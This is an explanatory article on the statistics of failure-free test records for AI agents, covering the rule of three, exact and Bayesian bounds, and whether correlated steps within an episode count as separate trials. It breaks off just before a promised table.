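# What thousands of failure-free agent steps show about failure rates when steps are correlated

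## What a test record with no failures can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. At each step it runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Before putting an agent to work, developers run it on test tasks and count how often it does something it should not. Even if that count is zero, the true failure rate could still be above zero, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate how high it could be. The calculation requires the number of independent trials, which is hard to determine for agents because a single run contains many steps that depend on each other.

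Suppose a developer runs an agent 100 times, each run takes 50 actions, and a reviewer checks all 5,000 actions and finds no failure. A rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, if each action counts as a trial, but 3/100, or 3%, if each run does.

Part of this fifty-fold gap is only a difference of units. A step is one action of the agent, such as a tool call or a message, which the reviewer judges as failed or not. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses a similar unit for logs of software agents, an action together with the observation that the agent received back. An episode is one run of the agent from a fresh start to its end. The per-step failure rate, p, is the expected number of failed steps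 in an episode divided by the expected number of steps. Someone who lets an agent send thousands of routine emails probably cares about p. The per-episode failure probability, Q, is the probability that an episode contains at least one failed step. It matters when a single failure, such as a deleted database, spoils the whole run.

The 0.06% figure refers to p and the 3% figure to Q, so they can both be correct. The dispute is over whether 100 episodes can support a claim about p as strong as 0.06%.

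### The exact bound and the rule of three

Take n trials, each with the same failure probability p (for episodes, put Q in its place). Assume that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one trial leaves the probabilities for all the others unchanged. The chance that every trial succeeds is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

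(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives this as the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method from 1934. The upper bound on the failure rate is 2.951% for 100 trials and 0.0599% for 5,000. A record with no failures gives the lowest bound possible for a test of its size, so 100 trials can't give a bound below 2.951% at this confidence level, however well the agent does.

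The rule of three follows from taking logarithms of both sides of the equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. For other confidence levels, the approximate bound is −ln(α)/n, where α is the error that the tester will tolerate (5% for a 95% bound). Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*.

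| Confidence | Constant | Exact bound, 100 clean trials | Exact bound, 5,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.28% | 0.046% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 2.95% | 0.060% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.50% | 0.092% |

The approximation slightly overstates the bound. In an exchange of letters, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculates that 3/n is 7.8% too high at 20 trials and still more than 2% too high at 80. The same letter misstates the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05. With 100 trials, that error would change the bound from 2.95% to 0.05%, so the formula is worth checking whenever a reported bound looks surprisingly low.

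The rule of three became popular through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisited one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast medium that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new medium, none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new medium's risk, which is twelve times the old medium's known risk. The old medium would also cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report gives almost no evidence about which of the two is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read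 of complication rates of zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. Kaur states that the trials must be approximately independent. That is often a fair assumption for separate prompts, each in a fresh conversation, but it is much harder to defend for the steps of an agent.

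### What 95% confidence means

If the agent's true Q is 3% or more, fewer than 5% of tests with 100 independent episodes would have no failures. A tester who sees no failures in such a test can conclude that either Q is below 3% or the result was luck that occurs less than one time in twenty. Some readers will find Eddings's interpretation, from the same exchange of letters, easier. If Q is at the exact 95% bound, a failure-free record is one-twentieth as likely as it would be for an agent that never fails.

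On either reading, the 95% describes how often the method is right over many uses, not the probability that this agent is safe. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate agents for 100 episodes each, where 990 of them have a 4% chance of failing in each episode and 10 never fail. About 17 of the 990 will finish with a clean record, alongside the 10 good ones. The bound is then wrong for only about 17 agents in 1,000, well within the 5% the method allows. Yet about 17 of the 27 agents with clean records have failure rates above the bound. Scholz points out that a statement of this kind contains two probabilities, the failure rate itself and the chance that the bound has missed it, and that people easily confuse them. Hanley (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* that people still do so after nearly a century of teaching.

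A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability that p lies below some figure, but the analyst must first choose a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed about p before the test. Jovanovic and Levy showed in 1997 that, with a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. But Winkler and colleagues used a prior centred on the old contrast medium's known risk and got 0.11% from the same 167 patients.

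The bound also limits only the average number of future failures. If Q is at most 3%, the next 100 episodes will contain at most three failing episodes on average, but a particular batch of 100 can easily contain more. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that people have wrongly read the 3 as a limit on the number of events in a second test of the same size. That limit holds with only about 87.5% to 93.75% confidence, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose.

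A clean record also does little to distinguish between two rates that are both well below the bound. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A record of 520 clean trials is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate over the other.

### Why the usual error bar shrinks to nothing

Most published error bars for AI tests come from a different formula, which does not work for a record with no failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results tends to follow a bell curve. The AI developer Anthropic describes the test questions as drawn from a "question universe", with the scores on repeated draws scattered around the average for the whole universe. If a share f of n trials failed, the standard error is the square root of f(1 − f)/n, and the usual 95% interval extends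 1.96 standard errors to either side of f. When f = 0, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this "clearly not right", and they also measured the formula's performance on small tests more generally. They simulated tens of thousands of test results from known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is small on average across these rates, but severe when failures are rare. An agent that fails in 1% of trials will complete 100 trials without a failure about 37% of the time, and each time the interval has zero width and misses the true rate.

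Their warning is about tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, but when there are no failures the formula gives an interval of zero width for any n, including 5,000 steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms that must keep their costs under a limit, proves that any valid bound must keep some width even when the sample shows no variation. The proof compares two distributions that can produce the same constant sample, one of which has a mean above the safety threshold. The expression 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the tolerated error, also appears in the proof.

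The usual corrections for correlated data fail in the same way. The clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of results from the same group, computed from how far each result lies from the average. On a record with no failures, every such distance is zero, so the standard error is zero too. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data and measures how much the answer varies. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a study of how to detect when agents go wrong, resamples whole episodes 1,000 times because the steps within them are correlated. This is sensible when the data contain both successes and failures, but every sample drawn from 100 failure-free episodes is also failure-free, so the answer doesn't vary.

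Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval (1927), which still has nonzero width when there are no failures, and they consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. Scholz prefers the more cautious method when the events are accidents or defects, and seems to be right for a clean safety record. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound after 100 clean trials is 2.6%, but an agent with a failure rate of 2.7% would produce such a record 6.5% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. Still, switching between these two formulas changes the bound by about a tenth, far less than the fifty-fold change from setting n to 5,000 instead of 100.

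### Why steps of one episode are not separate trials

If steps were independent, the exact per-step and per-episode bounds would be equivalent, because an agent with a 0.0599% chance of failing at each step would have a 2.951% chance of failing at least once in a 50-step episode.

Suppose two agents both have a per-step failure rate of 3%, and each runs for 5,000 steps split into 100 episodes. The first has a 3% chance of failing at each step, whatever came before, so its chance of a clean record is about 1 in 10^66. The second works perfectly in 97% of its episodes and fails at every step in the other 3%, so its chance of a clean record is 0.97^100, or nearly 5%. A clean record would therefore all but rule out the first agent but leave the second just about believable.

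Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, with some bunching of failures within episodes. All the steps of an episode serve the same task, so a confusing task or one that contains a trap can cause trouble at both step 5 and step 45. The steps also share a context. The model chooses each action after reading the instructions and a growing record of earlier actions and results, and anything misleading in that text can mislead it again. Mistakes can also carry forward, because an agent that misreads a file at the start may act on the misreading for the rest of the episode, and there is evidence that agents repeat their errors.

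The same problem arises when researchers predict whether a whole run will succeed by multiplying the confidence scores of its steps, which assumes that the steps are independent. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the product can be inaccurate even when every score is well calibrated, because an early observation error can affect every later decision. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks, using three models and two sets of surrounding software. Runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the generated text, and the small differences grew into different strategies. This suggests that much of what happens in a run is determined near its start, in which case the later steps are far from independent, although it is not a measurement of correlation between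 failures.

Episodes are more plausibly independent than steps because each one starts afresh, but their independence is still an assumption. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat repeated runs of a task as independent given that task's probability of success. They also distinguish between estimating an agent's success rate on the tested tasks and estimating it on new ones. More runs of the same tasks can make the first estimate as precise as one likes, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about untried tasks. A hundred episodes on ten tasks are therefore weaker evidence about new tasks than a hundred episodes on a hundred tasks.

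There are four ways to count the evidence in such a record. Counting by episode treats each of the 100 runs as one trial, however many steps it contains. Counting by step treats each of the 5,000 steps as an independent trial. Discounting reduces the 5,000 steps to a smaller effective number, according to how strongly outcomes within an episode are correlated (the intraclass correlation). The fourth method, for when the correlation is unknown, finds the highest per-step failure rate compatible with the record under any pattern of bunching.

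## The case for counting episodes

A tester who counts by episode treats each episode as one trial, because the start of an episode is the only point in the record where the agent acts without seeing any of its own earlier actions.

Software testers reached this position long before AI agents existed. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) wrote *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* for suppliers of the European Space Agency, who had to use tests on randomly chosen inputs to estimate how often a program would fail. Spacecraft software may carry out thousands of operations in one flight, so the tester has to decide how much activity makes up one test run. If the software works for a limited time and its successive operations are strongly correlated, Strigini and Littlewood recommend testing a whole mission as one run, or a whole phase if the phases are independent. The tester then estimates the probability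 that the software fails during a mission, which corresponds to Q.

Their reasons for expecting correlation apply fairly well to agents. A program's first failure may corrupt data in memory, or show that the data were already corrupt, and later operations use the same data. A control program's inputs also change gradually, so if it handles one input badly, it will probably handle the next badly too. An agent's context and its single task have similar effects. Every mechanism they list makes a failure more likely after an earlier one.

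In principle, a tester could remove the dependence by giving every variable that might affect the outcome a fresh, independent value before each operation. Strigini and Littlewood call this overkill. It would be necessary only because nobody knows which defects a program contains, and so which variables matter. They instead advise making each test run long enough that successive runs would also be independent in real operation.

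They also warn that wrongly assuming independence can cause errors in opposite directions. The agent from the previous section works perfectly in 97% of its episodes and fails at every step in the rest, so p is 3%. A tester who happened to see 100 clean episodes and treated their 5,000 steps as independent would put p below 0.06%, a fiftieth of its true value. Someone who knew p and multiplied the success probabilities of 50 steps would expect only 22% of episodes to finish without a failure, when 97% do. A tester who counted by episode would report a bound of 2.95% from the same 100 episodes, slightly below the true value.

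### What makes a start fresh

Strigini and Littlewood use the term "renewal point" for an event after which a program's behaviour restarts the same random process. Resetting the program can create one if the inputs after the reset are independent of those before it. For an agent, that means a separately drawn task as well as an empty context. They consider restarting the program for every run the least problematic method, but accept long continuous runs where restarting is impractical, as with a telephone switch.

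A long record can contain relatively few fresh starts. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a typical client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to put that number into the formula. They answer that one run lasts from boot-up to shut-down, and that everything the system receives in between forms a single input. If each machine restarted once a month (a made-up figure), the 100 million hours would contain about 137,000 runs.

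They doubt that even a reboot always gives a fresh start. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared when it boots so that it can use what remains from the previous run to start its random-number generator. This objection seems too strict in practice, since a leftover random seed is unlikely to make one failure follow another, though other leftovers could well do so.

An agent's edits to files and databases, the messages it sends and any notes it saves to memory can affect its later runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives formulas for estimating reliability from repeated "reset trials", assuming that earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones. A run that starts with an empty conversation still breaks this assumption if the agent finds a file it half-edited in the last run. The tester can restore a clean copy of the environment before each run or treat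 the linked runs as one long episode. Even with perfect resets, treating several runs of one task as separate trials gives that task too much weight, as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### The bound on a whole episode

If N episodes are independent and share the same failure probability Q, the exact formula for a clean record applies with episodes as the trials, and gives the 95% upper bound:

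Q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

This formula does not depend on what happens inside an episode, so the 2.95% figure for 100 episodes holds whether the agent fails at one step of a bad episode or at all 50.

One might expect a tester who somehow knew that the steps were independent to do better, with 5,000 trials to use instead of 100. But the per-step and per-episode bounds, which were equivalent in the example of 100 episodes, are equivalent for any N episodes of m steps each:

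1. The Nm clean steps bound the per-step failure rate at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(Nm)).
2. At that rate, an episode of m independent steps is clean with probability (1 − p)^m = (0.05^(1/(Nm)))^m = 0.05^(1/N).
3. The bound on Q is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/N), exactly as before.

The number of steps cancels out. Making the test episodes ten times as long would give 50,000 clean steps and lower the per-step bound to 0.006%, but each episode would then contain ten times as many opportunities to fail, and the bound on Q for these 500-step episodes would again be 2.95%. Extra steps do not tighten a claim about whole episodes of the length tested, even under the assumption most favourable to counting steps. (Claims about episodes of a different length need further assumptions.)

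Demonstrating a small value of Q therefore takes many episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that Q is at most 1% takes 299 clean episodes, at most 0.1% takes 2,995, and at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Ladkin and Littlewood give the last figure as 30,000 in their table for safety functions that run on demand. At ten minutes each, 30,000 episodes take 5,000 hours, although a developer can run many copies of the agent at once. Making the episodes longer would not reduce the number required.

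Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) counted the same way in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*. They tested the digital system that shuts down a research reactor in Idaho when conditions in one of its experimental cooling loops become abnormal. They simulated 10,000 accident scenarios and fed each one to the system as a series of sensor readings, usually between 100 and 18,000 sets per scenario. They found no failures, after attributing some early and late shutdown signals to inaccurate input and output hardware. They counted the test as 10,000 trials, although it contained at least a million sets of readings. This seems clearly right, because each scenario calls for one shutdown, however many readings lead up to it.

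The target was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and after 10,000 test scenarios without a failure, only the mean estimate met it. With a uniform prior, the mean of the Bayesian estimate after n scenarios without a failure is 1/(n + 2). The 95% upper bound from the same scenarios is about 3 in 10,000, so a tester who wanted 95% confidence in the target would have needed about three times as many.

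Even a strict bound on the failure probability per run can leave a fair chance of failure over a long period of use. Strigini and Littlewood calculate that 4,602 clean runs, again with a uniform prior, give a 99% probability that the failure probability per run is below 1 in 1,000. That record still leaves an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs. They recommend that buyers of critical software state their requirement as a probability of completing the planned period of use without a failure. By the same formula, 100 clean episodes leave about an even chance that at least one of the next 100 will fail.

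### Counting by episode in current AI tests

In their framework for agent reliability, Milletarì and Kundu define a sample as one whole attempt at a task, which a grader marks as a success or a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) bases an acceptance test on a count of episode outcomes. The test is for control programs that a vendor has trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and delivers without revealing how they work. An episode fails if the program misses its goal or if its accumulated safety costs over the episode exceed a set budget. The evaluator resets the simulator before each episode and draws a new starting state and new random disturbances, so that the outcomes are independent.

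They calculate that 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number would be 59. Neither figure depends on episode length.

The 45 is a calculated minimum. Their experiments used 10,000 episodes for each program at each level of disturbance, and most of the programs sometimes failed. One program stayed within its safety budget in all 10,000 undisturbed episodes of a task called SafetyAnt, and they put the upper bound on its probability of a safety violation at 0.04%. The record is clean only because they count a violation when an episode's safety costs exceed the budget of 100. The program's costs averaged about 30 per episode, so a tester who counted every costly step as a failure would have found many. The 0.04% bound therefore doesn't apply to Q, which counts an episode as failed after a single failed step.

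GS and colleagues also suggest that evaluators can add episodes as results come in. Their table gives a minimum of 77 episodes if one fails and 105 if two fail. These numbers are correct for a test whose length is set in advance, but not for one that grows after a failure. A program with a true failure probability of 5% has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 episodes with no failures. If the evaluator extends the test to 77 episodes after one failure, the program's total chance of passing rises to 14.5%, above the 10% that the certificate allows.

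### From episodes to steps

A user who needs p cannot get it directly from a bound on Q. One such user, in an example from Strigini and Littlewood, operates a spacecraft that misses one photograph, and the revenue from it, at each failure.

The two quantities are connected by b, the average number of failed steps in an episode that has at least one. A share Q of all episodes contain failures, with b failed steps each on average, and the remaining episodes contain none. The expected number of failed steps per episode is therefore Q × b. Dividing by the m steps in an episode gives

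p = Qb/m.

This holds however the failures depend on one another, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. Since Q is at most about 3/N, it follows that

p ≤ 3b/(Nm).

This is the rule of three with Nm/b in place of the number of trials, so Nm/b is the effective number of steps. The table shows how this number varies for 100 clean episodes of 50 steps.

| Failed steps per failing episode (b) | Effective number of steps | 95% upper bound on p |
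|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.059% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.118% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.295% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.590% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.951% |

The effective number ranges from the number of episodes, if every step of a failing episode fails, to the number of steps, if no episode has more than one failure. If steps are independent, it is very slightly below the number of steps, because two failures will occasionally occur in the same episode by chance. At the 95% bound, b would then be about 1.015.

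Real episodes differ in length, and this can make the worst case worse. The failures might fall mainly in the longest episodes, where there are more steps to spoil. If no episode can exceed some maximum length, the expected number of failed steps per episode is at most Q times that maximum, so

p ≤ (3/N) × (longest length ÷ mean length).

Suppose that 90 of the 100 episodes have 40 steps each and the other 10 have 140. The total is still 5,000 steps and the mean is still 50, but the bound on p rises from 2.95% to 8.26%. An agent that never failed in short episodes, but failed at every step in about 30% of long ones, would have this failure rate and a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. The maximum episode length has to hold for all the episodes that the claim covers, so a step limit built into the agent's software is safer to use than the length of the longest episode in the test.

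### The objection that this wastes information

Suppose one developer tests an agent for 100 episodes of 50 steps, another tests a different agent for 100 episodes of 500 steps, and neither sees a failure. If they count only episodes and assume nothing about b, both must report that p could be as high as 3%, even though the second developer has ten times as many failure-free steps. Someone who cares about p could reasonably object that this discards information.

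How much information the extra steps add depends on b. If failing episodes contain two failed steps on average for both agents, the bounds on p are 0.12% for the short episodes and 0.012% for the long ones, so the second developer's record is ten times as informative. But if every step in a failing episode fails, b is 50 for one agent and 500 for the other, and both bounds are 3%.

A clean record can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because b is an average over failing episodes and the record contains none. Suppose two agents each have a Q of 2.95% in 50-step episodes. The first fails at only one step in each failing episode, so its p is 0.059%, while the second fails at all 50, so its p is 2.95%. Both have a 5% chance of completing 100 clean episodes, so that record gives no reason to favour one agent over the other. A tester who reports 0.06% rather than 3% is relying on a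 belief about b that did not come from the record.

A developer may have good reason for such a belief, either from logs of an earlier version's failures or from knowing that the errors are isolated slips, such as a wrongly formatted date, that do not affect later steps. But old failures are an imperfect guide, because developers tend to fix the errors they have seen. Once the frequent, isolated errors are gone, the rest may be rare errors that ruin a whole episode, with a much larger b.

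The objection is strongest against the assumption that b equals m. Few agents would fail at every step of a failing episode, so a bound of 3% on p is probably too pessimistic for most of them. Even a rough limit on b would lower it. A tester with good reason to think that failing episodes contain no more than ten failed steps on average can lower the bound to 0.6%. The tester would need evidence that failures almost never come in groups to justify 0.06%.

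## The case for counting every step

We can sometimes tell from the nature of a failure alone that it can't come in groups. Suppose a company worries that an agent will delete the only copy of its customer database. The agent could do this at any of its 50 steps, but only once. The same is true of any failure that ends the episode, such as a crash.

### Failures that can happen only once

If an episode can contain at most one failure, then b = 1, and the identity p = Qb/m gives

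p = Q/m ≤ 3/(Nm).

For 100 clean episodes of 50 steps, the exact figure is 0.059%. This is the strongest argument for counting steps, because it requires independent episodes but assumes nothing about the steps within them. All the failures could come from one type of task, or all happen at step 12, and the bound would still hold.

The steps are in fact strongly dependent here, since one failure rules out all the others. Their correlation is nevertheless almost zero. Suppose that every step has the same failure probability p:

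1. Two steps of one episode never both fail, so the probability of a double failure is 0. If they were independent, it would be p².
2. The covariance is the difference between these, 0 − p² = −p².
3. The variance of a single step's outcome is p(1 − p).
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, −p²/(p(1 − p)) = −p/(1 − p).

When p is 0.059%, the correlation is −0.00059. (If some steps are riskier than others, the average correlation over all pairs of steps, measured around the overall rate, is the same.) Step counting therefore works without independence, as long as failures don't cluster. When failures are slightly less likely to occur together than they would be if independent, step counting is a little cautious. Treating all 5,000 steps as independent gives 0.0599%, just above the 0.0590% that applies here.

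The bound needs a small correction if failures cut episodes short, because failing episodes then contribute fewer steps to the average. In the worst case, every failure happens at the first step, and the bound rises to 0.061%.

Testers can easily overlook that the limit of one failure per run has to hold when the agent is in use. In the test procedure that Strigini and Littlewood consider least problematic, each run continues until the mission ends or the software fails, so an agent can't fail twice in one run. But in a clean record no failure ended a run early, so the data would look the same without this rule. If the deployed agent continues after an unnoticed mistake, b could be anything up to 50.

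A developer can also limit b. If the software around the agent ends an episode after the third failed step, b is at most 3 and the bound on p is about 0.18%. This works only for failures that the software can detect by itself, such as a rejected command, and not for a plausible but false statement in an email.

### Dependence that fades

Most failures can recur, so a tester who wants to count steps has to argue that the effects of each step soon disappear, leaving most pairs of steps nearly independent. Strigini and Littlewood's example is a telephone switch, which stores a huge amount of information about calls in progress, bills and the state of its lines. Setting up a realistic random state for each test would take too long, so testers run the switch under load for long periods and count calls. The calls are not strictly independent, because each one changes the stored data, a local event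 can prompt many calls to the same area, and one call may lead to another. Testers still treat them as nearly independent, for four reasons, not all of which apply to an agent that carries its whole context forward.

The details of one call, such as the number dialled, probably have little effect on whether the next call fails. An agent's steps are usually much more closely connected. The argument might still work for an agent that processes 50 unrelated invoices in a row, where misreading one has little effect on whether it misreads the next.

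Testers also expect most effects of a call to be short-lived, so calls far apart in time should fail almost independently. They can sometimes confirm this from the design, for example by checking that the switch completely overwrites a call's data when the call ends. An agent that keeps its full context overwrites nothing, so a misleading search result from step 5 is still there at step 45. Its influence may well weaken as more text accumulates, but this can't be measured from a record with no failures. An agent that regularly clears or summarises its context is more like the switch, provided the summary doesn't preserve the mistake.

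Testers handle unusual patterns of calls by defining separate operating modes, such as night traffic or an overload, and treating the calls within each mode as a random sample. This works fairly well for agents too, because a tester can sort their tasks by type. But the agent works on the same task for a whole episode, so the 5,000 steps still cover only 100 tasks. Sorting the tasks also won't reveal a trap the tester hasn't thought of.

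The remaining reason is that differences between locations, such as the local area code, should not affect failures. Strigini and Littlewood suggest a possible exception, in which switches with two-digit area codes behave differently from those with three-digit codes. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a worse case, in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but the program soon stopped working as intended when the assessors turned on a jammer. For an agent, the equivalent assumption might be that customer names and folder layouts don't affect failures, which a tester can check by varying them.

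Step counting depends most on the expectation that the effects of earlier steps fade, and a full context undermines that expectation. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for the standard formulas include statelessness, meaning that a program's output depends only on its current input. A language model keeps no memory between steps apart from its context, so it arguably meets this condition if the whole context counts as its input, leaving aside the randomness in how it picks words. But the conditions also require each input and its result to be independent of earlier ones, and the context at step 45 contains nearly everything that was in the context at step 44.

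Similar inputs can produce bursts of failures even in a program without memory. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) reports experiments on two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. The intervals between failures fitted a constant failure rate when the inputs were random and unrelated. When the inputs changed only slightly from cycle to cycle, the average failure rate was about the same, but a program became less likely to fail the longer it had gone without failing. Bishop's explanation is that each defect affects a connected region of the possible inputs. Once the inputs drift into such a region, the program keeps failing until they drift out, and they may then take a long time to return. All 30 defects that Bishop examined affected connected regions.

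In one of Bishop's simulations, a defect covered 10% of the input space and the input moved by at most 3% in each cycle. If the inputs had been unrelated, the program would have averaged nine successful cycles between failures. It averaged over 100, and after a long run without failure, the expected number of further successful cycles was more than 5,000. At that point, the program had a better than one-in-three chance of completing another 5,000 cycles without failing. A tester who counted those cycles as independent would put the failure rate below 0.06%, when it is about 10%. A hundred separate runs from random starting inputs would almost certainly have exposed the defect, since about ten would have started inside it.

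Bishop suggests speeding up such tests by changing the inputs faster than in real use. For an agent, that would probably mean running more episodes on more varied tasks, with fewer steps on each.

### Counting a burst by its start

A tester who expects failures to come in bursts can count each burst as one event that occurs at its first failed step. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a control program that repeats its work in short time frames, where a failure in one frame makes a failure in the next very likely. But if the bursts are far apart, their starts approximately follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate.

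Coin tossing shows why this works. Suppose someone tosses a coin many times and marks every toss that completes ten heads in a row. The toss after a marked one has an even chance of being marked too, so the marks come in groups that average two. If the person marks only the first toss of each group, the marks are rare and the position of one gives almost no information about the next. *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1990) includes runs of heads among its examples of a method for calculating how large the error in a Poisson approximation can be.

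Robert (2009), in *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values*, sets out the general theory for measurements that exceed a very high level, and the same reasoning applies to rare failed steps. The sequence must behave in the same way throughout, and extreme events far apart in it must be nearly independent. In the limit, the clusters then have Poisson positions, and the probability of seeing no event at all is e^(−θτ), where τ is the expected number of events and 1/θ is normally the average cluster size. A test of Nm steps has τ = Nmp, so setting this probability to 5% gives

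p ≈ 3/(θNm) = 3 × (average burst size)/(Nm).

*Asymptotic behavior of spatio-temporal point processes of exceedances* (2026) relies on two similar conditions. Separate segments of the series must become independent in the limit, and the number of events in one segment must not grow too large. For an agent, the obvious segment is an episode. The average cluster size is then b, which gives the same bound as in the previous section.

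The rate at which bursts start is at most 3/(Nm) per step, however long the bursts last. This bound is most useful for an agent that runs for weeks without restarting. If its log is a single episode of 50,000 clean steps, counting by episode gives N = 1 and an almost worthless upper bound of 95% on Q. But if the tester can show that the effects of a mistake disappear within a few hundred steps, and that the mix of work stays the same, the log supports a bound of 0.006% per step on the rate of burst starts.

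Counting every step helps much less when episodes have 50 steps. If each failing episode contains one burst, the rate of burst starts is Q/m, so its bound is just the bound on Q divided by m. Getting p still requires multiplying by the average burst size, which can't be estimated from a record with no failures.

Some users don't need to know the burst size. If the first failure destroys a spacecraft, only the start of the burst matters. Others need to know how long bursts last as well as how often they occur, because a physical system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors from its control software, as Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues note in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*. Similarly, an agent can probably tolerate mistyping a command if it corrects the mistake at the next step.

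### The size of a step is arbitrary

All these arguments give a rate per step, and the tester decides what a step is. Suppose a tester splits each of the 5,000 steps in two by counting the model's choice of a command and the text of the command separately. The record now contains 10,000 clean steps, and the step-counted bound falls from 0.06% to 0.03%, although the agent is no safer. The bound on Q is still 2.95%.

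Halving the bound is correct if a failed step always contains exactly one failed half, because each episode then has twice as many steps and the same number of failures. But if both halves fail together, b doubles too, so the failure rate per half-step is the same as the old rate per step, and the correct bound is still 0.06%.

Engineers faced this problem with software that runs continuously. Strigini and Littlewood remark that if such software fails at a constant rate, a test run could be infinitely short, which would make the number of runs meaningless. Ladkin and Littlewood express the reliability of continuous control functions per hour, even though the software samples its inputs hundreds of times a second. At 100 samples a second, 3,000 hours contain more than a billion samples. The bound on the hourly failure rate from 3,000 clean hours is 1 in 1,000, and doubling the sampling rate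 wouldn't change it.

Failures per hour is a poor measure for an agent whose speed depends on the hardware. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi divide continuous operation into runs that correspond to tasks the user cares about, which seems a better model for agents. A failure rate per email sent or per file changed still means the same thing after a developer reorganises the agent's internal steps.

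### An average can hide a dangerous step

Suppose an agent spends 49 steps reading and drafting, then publishes the result at step 50. If it never fails while drafting but makes a serious mistake in 2.95% of publications, p is 0.059%. The step-counted bound is correct, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether to let the agent publish, because the record contains only 100 publications and the 4,900 earlier steps are no evidence about how often publishing fails.

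Risk may also rise more gradually over later steps. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) credit Strigini (1996) with the point that failures can become correlated because a program's environment grows more stressful during operation. Something similar might happen to an agent as its files become more tangled and its context fills up.

Strigini and Littlewood discuss a control program that works very differently in a narrow temperature range that occurs 1% of the time. A random test might miss this range, so they suggest fixing the share of test cases that fall within it, and raising that share above 1% if failures there seem more likely or would do more harm. An agent's irreversible actions should be tested the same way. If they make up 1% of its steps, a failure-free record of 5,000 steps contains only 50 of them. Even if each comes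 from a different episode, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 5.8%, about a hundred times the bound on the average rate for all steps.

### Which way the error goes

Wrongly assuming independence can make a reliability claim too optimistic or too pessimistic. Chen and Mills (1996), in *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, showed that correlation between test runs can't generally be ignored when estimating reliability. Strigini and Littlewood warn of both errors, which arise at different stages. Positive correlation in testing makes the estimated failure rate too optimistic, while positive correlation in operation makes a mission prediction based on the correct rate too pessimistic. When both are present, the final prediction can err in either direction.

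The table illustrates this with agents that fail at every step of some tasks and never fail on the others. In each case, the tester has seen 5,000 steps without a failure, treats them as independent, and uses the resulting bound to predict the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps of real use.

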